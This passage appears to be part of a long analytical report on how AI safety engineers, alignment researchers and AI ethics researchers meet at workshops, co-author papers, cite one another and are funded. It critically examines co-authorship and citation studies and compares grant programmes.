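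By then alignment had a larger place at ordinary conferences. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, runs a series of Alignment Workshops for machine-learning researchers and policy experts. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) lists six earlier host cities and gives the aim as understanding and reducing risks from artificial general intelligence. AAAI created a special track on alignment for its main conference in January 2026. One session, listed in *AIA track oral talks 1* (2025), included talks on overseeing advanced systems, on manipulative design in chatbots, and on reporting incidents, a long-standing practice in safety engineering. SoLaR's *List of accepted papers*, from a workshop at NeurIPS, is similarly mixed, with papers on attacks against language models, on law, and on designing AI for different cultures.

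### Where engineers and alignment researchers shared a room

Safety engineers already had their own conference, SAFECOMP, which has covered the safety of computer systems since 1979. In 2018 it added WAISE, a workshop on "artificial intelligence safety engineering". Engineers at WAISE could assume that everyone present knew what a hazard analysis was.

SafeAI was bolder because its organisers took the engineers' questions to an AI conference. It first met at AAAI in Honolulu in January 2019. Its organisers included CSER, which had also helped to organise the Puerto Rico meeting. CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) reports 22 papers. One keynote speaker ran a US military research programme on assured autonomy, and the other, Francesca Rossi of IBM, spoke on "ethically bounded AI". A sister workshop, AISafety, started that August at IJCAI, another large AI conference, with many of the same organisers,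 according to dblp's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety)*.

The 2021 SafeAI workshop is a good test of whether meeting together was enough to connect the different groups. *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo et al., 2021) describes the aim of connecting short-term with long-term perspectives and industry with universities. The committee could have done this, since it included Stuart Russell, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and Roman Yampolskiy from alignment, and John McDermid, Rick Salay and the self-driving car specialist Philip Koopman from engineering. The ethics community had much less of a presence. Barocas and Hardt were not on the committee, nor were Buolamwini and Gebru, who wrote *Gender Shades*.

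The committee accepted 13 of 44 submissions as full papers. The table sorts them by what their titles treat as the safety problem.

| Session in 2021 | Dependable components | Attacks and fakes | Goals and conduct of agents | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic safety and anomaly assessment | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assurance of AI-based systems | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial machine learning and trustworthiness | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
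| Safe autonomous agents | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **All** | **6** | **2** | **5** | **0** |

Sorting by title is rough, and another reader might move a paper or two, but the pattern would remain. The first column contains papers on predicting crashes in a driving simulator and on measuring how thoroughly a test has exercised a neural network. The third contains papers on agents that can modify themselves and on penalties for side effects, one of the *Concrete Problems*. Four of the five papers in that column were in the same session. The fifth, on the safety properties of a technique that learns logical rules, was in a session with a British defence laboratory's paper on testing and a paper on automated driving.

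None of the 13 papers or 11 posters was about fairness. One paper covered face recognition, but it dealt with protecting the software from deliberate attacks, not with which people it misidentifies. A poster proposing a way to grade the maturity of an organisation's AI ethics came closest to the ethics community's work.

To get people talking, the organisers gave each paper ten minutes, had a discussant criticise the papers in each session, and then had the speakers debate as a panel. But they grouped papers by topic, so engineers mostly debated other engineers. If they had put the paper on self-modifying agents in the same session as the one on test coverage, the speakers would have had to discuss how anybody could test an agent that rewrites itself.

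The workshop was slightly bigger in 2023. *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports 48 submissions and 17 full papers. By the same rough sorting, papers on attacks rose from two to seven, while those on agents' goals and conduct fell from five to three. Again, none were on fairness, although Roel Dobbe, who had taken Leveson's ideas to FAccT, had joined the committee. Russell and two others discussed general intelligence and alignment on one panel, while speakers from Thales, the car-parts maker Valeo and a French public laboratory discussed trustworthy industrial systems on a separate one.

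One 2023 session did mix the two, combining two papers on learning what people want from a machine, one co-written by Russell, with a paper on detecting when a model's data has drifted from what it was trained on. These subjects belong together because a system that has learned people's wishes in one setting may apply them badly in another.

AISafety was much smaller by August 2024. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* that it received 11 submissions and accepted eight. The organisers had added a question about safeguarding language models to their call for papers, which also asked whether engineers should give systems a "bounded morality". The accepted papers were mostly about robustness, privacy and detecting unusual or machine-written text, and one keynote was about certifying AI for aircraft. None of the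 eight titles is about an agent's goals. The organisers give no reason for the small number of submissions, and the comparison with SafeAI is imperfect because the two workshops had different host conferences. Still, a mixed workshop depends on people who could submit elsewhere, and alignment researchers had more alternatives in 2024 than in 2019.

### An association for "safe and ethical" AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has both "safe" and "ethical" in its name. CDAC Network, a humanitarian group and IASEAI member, traces the association to the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Russell chaired a steering committee from May 2024, and the association became a non-profit company in November 2024. It now has more than 2,000 members. Its council includes Rossi, along with Margaret Mitchell, who proposed model cards, and Sasha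 Luccioni, both of the AI company Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute gave it $1.85 million in 2025 and, according to the institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026), another $1.95 million in July 2026.

The first IASEAI conference took place at the OECD in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025. Attendance was free but by invitation, and people applied with a statement of interest or a proposed talk, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. *The path to safe, ethical AI*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, reports over 40 talks, on subjects including safety engineering, human values and disinformation.

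One of those talks, by Evi Micha, combined concerns that the communities usually handle separately. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer and fitting a statistical formula to the replies. Micha treated this as a kind of election, in which many people's preferences must produce one result. She showed that the usual formula breaks basic principles of voting theory, and proposed other rules. Alignment researchers had treated the formula as a way to learn what people want, but her result also raises the ethics community's question of whose wishes count when people disagree.

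The audience was less varied than the programme. A representative of an American advocacy group, writing in Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), thought the conference had mainly gathered people already committed to AI safety. The second conference, at UNESCO in Paris from 24 to 26 February 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026). Some of its sessions still grouped people from similar backgrounds. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes one on human rights and social norms whose speakers included two people from the same policy centre and one from a human-rights organisation.

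IASEAI's proceedings, published in July 2026, are more varied than SafeAI's ever were. They list 58 papers alphabetically by first author. The 25 from Li to Scher make a reasonable sample, since a surname has little to do with a research topic. About seven of those 25 concern fairness, privacy, legal rights or companies' environmental claims. Four concern the most advanced models or superintelligence, including a test of whether models can act stealthily and a draft treaty to prevent superintelligence from being built too early. Three are about approving, testing or controlling vehicles and other machines. The rest cover subjects such as mental health, data centres and public opinion.

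Most of these papers would have suited one of the older conferences, and a reader who came for the treaty could easily skip the paper on biased recommendations. A few could not have come from one community alone. For example, "From Refusal to Recovery", by Ravi Pandya and colleagues, applies control theory, the mathematics that engineers use to keep a machine within safe limits, to the safeguards on generative AI. Most current safeguards simply refuse when a conversation or task goes wrong, and the researchers want a system that steers back to safety instead.

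## Who writes with whom, and who cites whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), also in IASEAI's proceedings, maps co-authorship at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. It reports that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either "safety" or "ethics". "Safety" here covers roughly the alignment community's work, plus research on making models robust and explainable. The 83.1% depends heavily on how Roytburg and Miller sorted papers and people into the two groups.

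### Sorting the papers

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from the main machine-learning and language-processing conferences, AIES, FAccT, and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Their first filter kept any paper that used at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "disparate impact". On papers they had labelled by hand, the filter caught about nine in ten safety papers and eight in ten ethics papers, but it also let through many unrelated ones. A language model then screened the remaining titles and abstracts and removed papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with more than 90% of them.

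Each paper's score is the share of its matching keywords that come from the safety list, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. Papers that score 1 are "pure" safety, those that score 0 are pure ethics, and the rest are "mixed". Authors get scores in the same way, from all their papers together. The researchers excluded anyone with only one paper from the author network, because they would have made it too sparse to analyse.

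| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 | 6,442 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |

Fewer than one paper in ten is mixed, meaning it covers both safety and ethics, but 51% of these authors are classified as mixed. Many people apparently publish on both subjects, usually in separate papers. However, a single ethics keyword in one paper is enough to classify a safety researcher as mixed. One phrase could also match both keyword lists, because "AI transparency" is listed under safety and "transparency" under ethics.

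### Homophily in a network of six people

*Homophily* is the share of ties in a network that join members of the same group. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal work on safety and have all written papers with one another. Dee, Eva and Fay work on ethics and have done the same. Cal and Dee have also written a paper together. Six of the seven ties are within a group, so homophily is 6/7, or about 86%.

The safety researchers have four ties, three among themselves and one between Cal and Dee, so their rate is 3/4, or 75%. The ethics rate is also 75%. Both are lower than the overall rate because the tie between Cal and Dee counts in each group's rate but only once overall.

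To judge whether 86% is high, researchers compare it with a *null model*, an artificial version of the network in which group membership has no effect on who works with whom. One kind keeps the ties and assigns the labels at random. Three safety labels and three ethics labels can be assigned in 20 ways, and on average 40% of ties join people with the same label. Only the original arrangement and the one with every label switched reach 86%. Random labelling would therefore produce this result one time in ten, which is too often to rule out chance.

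Another kind keeps the labels and each person's number of ties but swaps their partners. For example, the ties Ana–Ben and Eva–Fay become Ana–Fay and Ben–Eva. This tests whether a few people with many ties could have produced the pattern without any preference for their own group.

### What the 83.1% counts

In the real network, homophily was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. Roytburg and Miller ran each null model 1,000 times and found that chance would produce such figures far less than 1% of the time.

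The overall figure is higher than both group figures for the same reason as in the small example. The three percentages imply that out of every 100 ties, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers, and 17 join one of each. If the same people had chosen partners without regard to group, about 49 ties in 100 would have joined one of each, and homophily would have been about 51%. The real network therefore has about a third as many cross-group ties as random mixing would produce.

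The separation is clear, but Roytburg and Miller's description of it is not quite right. They write that over four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused" on safety or on ethics. By their own definitions, such authors have written only pure safety papers or only pure ethics papers. Nobody in one group can have written a paper with somebody in the other, so homophily among them would have to be 100%. The 17 cross-group ties must therefore involve people with mixed records.

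The three percentages are consistent only if the calculation had no third group. With a safety rate of 73.5% and an ethics rate of 68.2%, the reported 83.1% is the highest overall rate possible, and any ties to a separate "mixed" group would have lowered it. The calculation must therefore have assigned people who have written on both subjects, about half of the network, to one side or the other, and the paper does not explain how.

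The method itself also produces some homophily, because authors get their labels from their papers and co-authors share papers. If Ana and Ben have only published together, they will have the same score whatever they study. Assigning labels to authors at random breaks this connection, which makes the chance figure of about 51% too low. It would be fairer to shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate each author's label.

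Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, in which two papers are linked if they share an author. Homophily was lower in this network, at 71.2%. For safety papers it was only 46.5%, so more than half of their counted links were to ethics papers. Each of these links comes from a person who has written at least one paper of each kind. Roytburg and Miller attribute the links to a small number of "bridge" authors, and the rate for safety papers did rise to 62.0% when they removed the 400 best-connected authors. But the data include 2,328 such authors, so a few people can hardly account for all the links.

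### Bridges and distances

The abstract also claims that "just 5% of papers" are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the body of the study measures authors, not papers. It takes a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, finds the shortest chain of co-authors that joins them, and records whether the chain passes through one of the best-connected people in the network. The version published in July 2026 still has "papers" in its abstract.

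| Share of shortest chains between the fields that pass through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Partners swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

If the researchers had divided the same people into two groups at random, 86.4% of the chains between the groups would have run through the same top 5%, compared with the 88.1% they found. The difference of 1.7 points is statistically significant but small. Both figures are high because, in any field, people who write many papers with many colleagues connect everybody else.

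Roytburg and Miller's own figures contradict their further claim that the connections are unusually fragile and that removing top authors damages them far more than it damages the null models. Removing 200 authors lowered the top 5% figure by 37 points in the real network, compared with 39 points in the null model with shuffled labels and 59 points in the one with swapped partners.

A third measurement is how many pairs of researchers are connected by a short chain of co-authors. Two people who have written together are one step apart, and two who share a co-author are two steps apart.

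| Longest chain allowed | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9% of mixed pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random, which is evidence of a gap between the fields. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps, so part of the apparent gap is due to how scattered the ethics community is. At three steps, mixed pairs are the least connected of all. At seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and the average for the two fields is not statistically significant.

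The comparison with 21.5% may also exaggerate the gap. The three figures for five steps, weighted by the numbers of pure safety and pure ethics authors, average about 18.6%, which is much closer to the 16.9%. Random labels could only produce a figure as high as 21.5% if some of them went to better-connected people outside those two groups, probably the mixed authors.

Safety researchers at these conferences write papers with ethics researchers much less often than chance would predict, but the evidence that the connection between the two fields depends on a handful of people is weak.

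### Different words and some shared problems

People who never write together may still study the same problems. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the texts of 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers are all those published at AIES and FAccT since 2018. Alignment has no comparable conference, so they took the safety papers from an earlier literature review and from the publications, including preprints, of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

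Some words appear almost exclusively on one side. "Injustice", "disparity" and "recourse" belong to the ethics papers, and so does "facial recognition". "Catastrophic", "bugs" and "backdoor" belong to the safety papers. (A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.)

Ethics and safety papers also differ in the risks they discuss. Ethics papers are almost the only ones to discuss software that manages workers, data collected without consent, the unequal effects of AI's environmental damage, and the difference between how fair a system is and how fair people think it is. Safety papers are almost the only ones to discuss outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signal, AI systems that collude or improve themselves, and language models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached their answers.

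Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then drew up a list of risk categories for each field and applied both lists to every paper. They highlight seven risks that both fields study, usually to answer different questions.

| Shared risk | Main concern in ethics papers | Main concern in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Models that people cannot explain | Explanations that are missing, or that the person affected cannot act on | Understanding a model's inner workings in order to monitor and control it |
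| Wrong assumptions about what a system should do or can do | Breakdowns in communication between people and AI, and biases that emerge in use | Requirements and capabilities that designers specified wrongly |
| Poor benchmarks and results that others cannot reproduce | Fair and equitable outcomes | Poor performance, misuse and uncontrollable capabilities |
| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability throughout a system's life |
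| Secrecy about training data | Where the data came from, and whether they include copyrighted or abusive material | What a model memorises, and how its data affect its abilities |
| Data that change after training | Whether the model stays fair | Whether the model keeps working |
| Malicious use | Unethical commands and, more recently, ways around a model's safeguards | Ways around safeguards, and poisoned training data |

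The sixth row shows how close the two fields can be. The mix of patients at a hospital changes after it buys a prediction tool, and the tool becomes less accurate. A safety researcher would measure the overall loss of accuracy, and a fairness researcher would check whether accuracy fell mostly for one group of patients. They could use the same data and much of the same mathematics.

The two fields also share methods. Researchers in both try to learn people's values and preferences and build them into AI systems, and they use techniques that show which parts of an input led to a decision.

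One of the two researchers assigned all the categories from titles and abstracts, and nobody independently checked the assignments. The choice of papers also matters, because a set made up of two whole conferences will differ in more than subject from a set gathered laboratory by laboratory.

AIES and FAccT also publish only a minority of ethics research. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 4,226 ethics papers they found, 65.8% appeared at general machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Their ethics category is broad and includes nearly a thousand papers on privacy, many of which may be technical. Still, a comparison that takes its ethics papers only from AIES and FAccT leaves out the ethics researchers who publish at the same conferences as safety researchers, so it may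 make the fields look further apart than they are.

Almost no safety research appears at the ethics conferences. Silva and Oduro found that 97.1% of 2,182 safety papers had appeared at the general conferences, and only 63 at AIES, FAccT and a smaller conference, EAAMO. Safety grew from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics, which made up 6.0%. So the two fields now often present at the same conferences, but mostly at ones where both are small minorities.

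Safety and ethics researchers still use different vocabularies, even when they publish at the same conference. Only 8.8% of the safety papers used the language of ethics. Silva and Oduro also found papers showing that filters for toxic language can harm speakers of African American English. Although such filters are a safety measure, the papers described the harm as an ethics problem.

### References to the other field

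Co-authorship is a strict test of contact, since a safety researcher may use fairness research for years without writing a paper with a fairness researcher. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship partly because citations are a noisy signal of how readers received a work. They acknowledge that they measured social separation, which does not rule out an exchange of ideas.

Few citation studies cover both communities. Laufer and colleagues found no large safety or alignment cluster around FAccT, but their analysis stopped with the 2021 conference, before most of the growth in safety research. A proper test would count the citations in each direction and compare them with the number expected from the sizes of the two fields.

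Another part of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study comes closest to that test. They used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to check the full text of all but 19 of their 3,555 papers for references to the other field. About 75% of the ethics papers never mentioned safety research, and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned ethics research. Most of the remaining papers made only superficial references. The researchers assigned these and the papers with no references, 95.4% in total, to "disengagement", one of four ways they say the fields can deal with each other.

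A paper could be classed as "disengagement" because it had no reason to mention the other field, although the word suggests a deliberate refusal. A paper on how a robot can explore a warehouse safely, for example, may not need to cite research on biased hiring software. The study also has no equivalent of the shuffled labels, so it can't show how many references to expect between two neighbouring fields whose researchers are on good terms. Cardiologists and kidney specialists presumably don't cite each other in many of their papers.

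Safety papers mentioned ethics more often (40%) than ethics papers mentioned safety (25%). But ethics papers that mentioned safety were more likely to reject the other field's framing of the problem (5.5%) than safety papers that mentioned ethics (0.9%). This is one reason to be careful with citation counts, since a paper may cite work to argue that it should never have been done.

The scores for how deeply papers engaged with the other field are fairly rough. The researchers scored 272 papers themselves, and on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the model was at first only 0.48 for one scale and 0.38 for the other. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores when the reasons convinced them, so the higher figures are not an independent check. The finding that a large share of papers never mention the other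 field depends on a simpler judgement and is probably more reliable.

### The missing engineers

Neither map covers safety engineers. Roytburg and Miller included no engineering conference or journal, and they told their language model to reject papers that merely apply AI to another field. A paper on certifying a neural network for an aircraft would have been unlikely to appear at any of the twelve conferences, and the model might have rejected it if it had.

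The exclusion predates these studies. *RAFT* (2021), a set of tests for text-classification programs, includes the task of recognising research on the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Its instructions generally leave out papers on the safety of autonomous vehicles but include papers on the foundations of decision theory for AGI. Inclusion depends on motive, so a paper does not count if somebody would probably have written it without any concern about transformative AI, however much it does for safety.

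Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took a broader view in their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which supplied part of the safety collection for the later study. In November 2023 they searched two large databases for research on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". After adding papers cited in influential works and reading the candidates, they kept 383. They sorted these by the risk each one addressed. From most to least common, the risks were:

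1. Noisy or unusual data, which cause a model to make mistakes
2. Too little monitoring, including models that nobody can interpret
3. Misunderstood requirements
4. Too little control, including goals that differ from what people want
5. Unsafe exploration by agents that learn by trial and error
6. Deliberate attacks
7. Conditions that change over time
8. Undesirable behaviour, including resistance to correction and existential risk

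The last and smallest group contains the subjects that outsiders most associate with AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering. They compare research on noisy data to reliability engineering, and research on constrained agents to control theory.

The method partly produced this result. A search for "robust" will find many papers on robust classifiers, which is why noisy data led the list. The review also relied mainly on peer-reviewed work, while alignment researchers publish much of theirs on forums and as preprints. But Silva and Oduro's data, which cover later years and use a narrower definition of safety, point the same way. Four subjects closely tied to catastrophe (control of untrusted models, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk) account for only 28 of the 2,182 papers. Nearly three quarters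 are about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. At the big conferences, research called "safety" is mostly technical work on existing models.

The comparison with engineering is based on what papers study, so it gives little information about the people who write them. A paper on noisy data can share a goal with reliability engineering even if its authors have never read a safety standard or met a safety engineer. The review also excluded papers whose results applied to only one use, such as a single type of vehicle or medical device. Safety engineers start from a stated use, so this rule would have removed much of their work.

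### Counts that include the engineers

The broadest figures come from *Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University. It reports that researchers published about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. The yearly number roughly quadrupled over that period. These articles averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. The averages show that people read the safety articles but don't identify who those readers were.

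ETO deliberately uses a very broad definition of AI safety. The prominent clusters in its first analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, included algorithmic fairness and gender bias, as well as data poisoning and explainable models. ETO's definition therefore covers much of the work that Roytburg and Miller place on the other side of a divide from AI safety.

The counts in the table differ by more than a factor of 100, mainly because the researchers defined the field differently and searched different collections of papers.

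| Source | Period | "Safety" papers | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's earlier review | To November 2023 | 383 | Mainly peer-reviewed work with a stated safety motive and general results |
| Silva and Oduro | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | Misalignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems, and interpretability |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 mixed | The same subjects, plus general work on robustness and explanation |
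| ETO | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | Anything commonly linked to AI safety, including fairness |

ETO's figures are estimates. Its staff wrote simple rules for recognising safety articles, such as checking for certain keywords, and kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time on a sample. They used these rules to roughly label a larger set of articles, then trained a classifier on those articles. Some of the 45,000 articles will therefore have nothing to do with safety.

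The definition seems to include engineers. In ETO's latest figures, for 2019 to 2024, the German car-parts maker Robert Bosch is eighth among companies, with 93 articles, ahead of the chip-maker Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, but both publish a good deal of safety research on their own websites, which a count of academic articles can easily miss.

ETO also tracks research on "autonomy", which covers self-driving vehicles and systems of several cooperating machines. Its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports about 23,000 articles on the subject between 2019 and 2024, with Bosch, BMW and Honda among the leading companies. Safety engineers probably wrote some of these, but much research on self-driving cars is about making them drive well, and the category leaves out the safety of chemical plants, railways and medical devices. Neither set of figures shows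 whether Bosch's engineers write with or cite alignment or fairness researchers.

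## Who pays, and whether the communities compete

Bosch can pay its own staff to study the safety of its products. Researchers at universities and non-profits usually need a grant, and must describe their work in terms that suit a funder. Each community relies mostly on its own funders. Industry, military agencies and an engineering charity pay for work on dependable systems. American foundations with a long interest in civil rights support much of the work on fairness, and a few people who made fortunes in technology support most of the independent work on alignment.

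### Paying for dependable systems

John McDermid's group at York ran one of the better-documented engineering programmes. The University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* describes a £12 million initiative that ran from 2018 to 2023, funded by the university and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that owns a ship-inspection company. The foundation's *Helping develop the new autonomous world, safely* gives the investment as £10 million, so the university presumably supplied the rest. According to the University of York, a review for the foundation had found that the difficulty of assuring and regulating robots was one of the biggest obstacles to benefiting from them.

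The programme therefore paid for "demonstrators", projects that tried out safety methods on real applications. The University of York's *Up to £500,000 awards available for demonstrator projects* (2018) announced the first call, for up to ten projects. The next year, five teams shared just over £1.2 million for work in fields such as driving, social care and manufacturing, according to the university's *£1.2 million invested in research to build trust and confidence* (2019). York funded 26 demonstrators in all. The programme's successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, is a £10 million partnership with the same charity, and companies add smaller sums. For example, DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy* reports that a project with DNV, a Norwegian certification company, supports two doctoral students.

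The US military's research agency, DARPA (2017), launched its Assured Autonomy programme with driverless vehicles and drones in mind. It said that physical trials alone could take decades to show that such a machine is as safe as a human operator, a difficulty that also arises at the higher safety integrity levels. DARPA wanted tools to produce evidence that a system meets its stated safety goals and to update that evidence as the system learns. It was therefore funding research on systems that keep learning in use, which TR 5469 later left out. Its announcement did not include a budget.

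European governments often share the cost with industry. KI Absicherung, a German project led by Volkswagen, ran from 2019 to 2022 with a budget of about €41 million, a little under half of it public money. Its partners tried to build an assurance case for a neural network that detects pedestrians. The European Union put just under €4 million into SAFEXPLAIN, a three-year project on explainable AI for cars, trains and spacecraft.

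Most money for safety engineering probably never appears as a grant. A carmaker that has to show its brakes meet ISO 26262 pays engineers and assessors from the car's development budget, and does not usually publish how much of it went to safety.

### Paying for fairness

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities, ran a fairness programme with Amazon. Each intended to provide about $10 million over three years, an NSF official said in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). In its 2021 call, NSF offered grants of $600,000 to $1 million for work on subjects including bias, transparency and accountability. One example it gave of such work was proving that certain fairness criteria are inconsistent with each other, as Chouldechova had done. NSF said it would award up to $9.5 million to the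 2022 winners.

Applicants had to show "computational innovation", and the lead researcher needed expertise in computer science. NSF acknowledged that choosing a measure of fairness goes beyond technology, and it welcomed social scientists as partners. It also wanted the research to help people accept AI systems. A project to show that the police should not use face recognition, however accurate, would have been a poor fit. Amazon had no say in which proposals won, but it had a commercial interest in the subject, and its own face-analysis software had done badly in Raji and Buolamwini's audit.

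Companies also employ ethics researchers, but they do not publish what these teams cost, and they can close them quickly. Twitter dismissed most of its ethics team in November 2022, and Microsoft had closed its ethics and society team by March 2023.

The largest pledge came in October 2025, when ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar, announced $500 million over five years under the name Humanity AI. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) lists five priorities: democracy, education, the humanities and culture, work, and security. Under "security" the foundations mention both the engineers' typical case, driverless cars, and the ethics community's, automated decisions about credit.

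Humanity AI's members will grant much of the $500 million from their own portfolios rather than through a common fund, an arrangement that Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) calls "aligned grantmaking". The much smaller pooled fund awarded $8 million, or 1.6% of the pledge, in May 2026 and set aside $10 million for an open call, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The recipients listed in Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* include the AI Now Institute and DAIR, a research institute that Timnit Gebru founded. Each received $500,000. Another $3 million went to a project that will use public libraries to ask communities how they want AI to develop.

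### Paying for alignment

After its Puerto Rico meeting, the Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years. Elon Musk had promised $10 million for the programme, according to Kumar (2015) in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker linked to effective altruism, added $1,186,000 to a first round that would otherwise have been worth about $6 million.

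The institute asked for work on keeping AI "robust and beneficial", a phrase broad enough to cover many kinds of projects. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received money to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Other teams studied how AI could explain its decisions, how it would affect the economy, and how people could keep control of weapons.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2025 its fund for advanced AI and a related fund for global catastrophes made about $400 million in public grants. Other large donors gave tens of millions each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, gave about $35 million, mostly from Jaan Tallinn.

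Governments have also made grants. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund whose partners include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business.

The AI companies may spend more than any of these donors, but they do not publish comparable figures. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had then secured. The team broke up within a year, and *Fortune* reported that it had never received that share. Outsiders could not easily have put a dollar value on the promise even if OpenAI had kept it. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that holds a large stake in the company, has committed at least $1 billion over a year, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. That sum covers medical research and jobs as well as "AI resilience", and the announcement does not break down the total.

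### What the sums show

The table divides each sum by the number of years it was meant to cover.

| Programme | Main purpose | Kind of figure | Total | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| York's autonomy programme | Engineering | Programme budget | £12 million | 6 | £2 million (about $2.6 million) |
| NSF and Amazon | Fairness | Planned grants | $20 million | 3 | $6.7 million |
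| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Alignment | Planned grants | $7 million | Up to 3 | At least $2.3 million |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Engineering, partly with alignment money | Planned grants | $20 million | 2 | $10 million |
| Humanity AI | Fairness, rights and work | Pledge | $500 million | 5 | $100 million |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | Alignment and other catastrophic risks | Grants listed publicly | About $400 million | 1 | About $400 million |

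The first four rows are reasonably comparable, and the amounts are all small. The last two cover a different period and a different scale of giving. Coefficient Giving's listed grants in 2025 came to about four times what Humanity AI's members would give each year if they spread their pledge evenly. Among private foundations that publish figures, alignment now clearly receives the most money of the three causes.

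That comparison is a poor guide to total spending because it leaves out the salaries of safety engineers in industry and alignment researchers at the AI companies. A pledge may also include grants that a foundation would have made anyway. Official listings can be incomplete too. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* warns that the award amounts shown for the fairness programme leave out Amazon's share. Any total would count some money twice, once when a donor gives it to an intermediary and again when the intermediary passes it on.

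### An alignment grant in engineers' language

The NSF programme Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is an example of funding that gets counted twice. Open Philanthropy gave it $5 million for NSF to pass on to researchers and filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", but the call for proposals was written mostly in the language of safety engineering.

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $10 million a year for two years. A "learning-enabled system" is any system with a machine-learning component, such as a car with a learned pedestrian detector. Applicants had to:

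- identify the learned components and explain why they suited the system;
- state in plain English what safety meant for the system as a whole;
- list the assumptions about its surroundings under which it would be safe;
- provide a way to establish how far it had the promised safety properties, and test that method rigorously.

NSF would consider the programme successful if future developers could explain informally why a system was safe to use in unpredictable conditions and then back the explanation with rigorous evidence, a combination that an engineer at York would call an assurance case.

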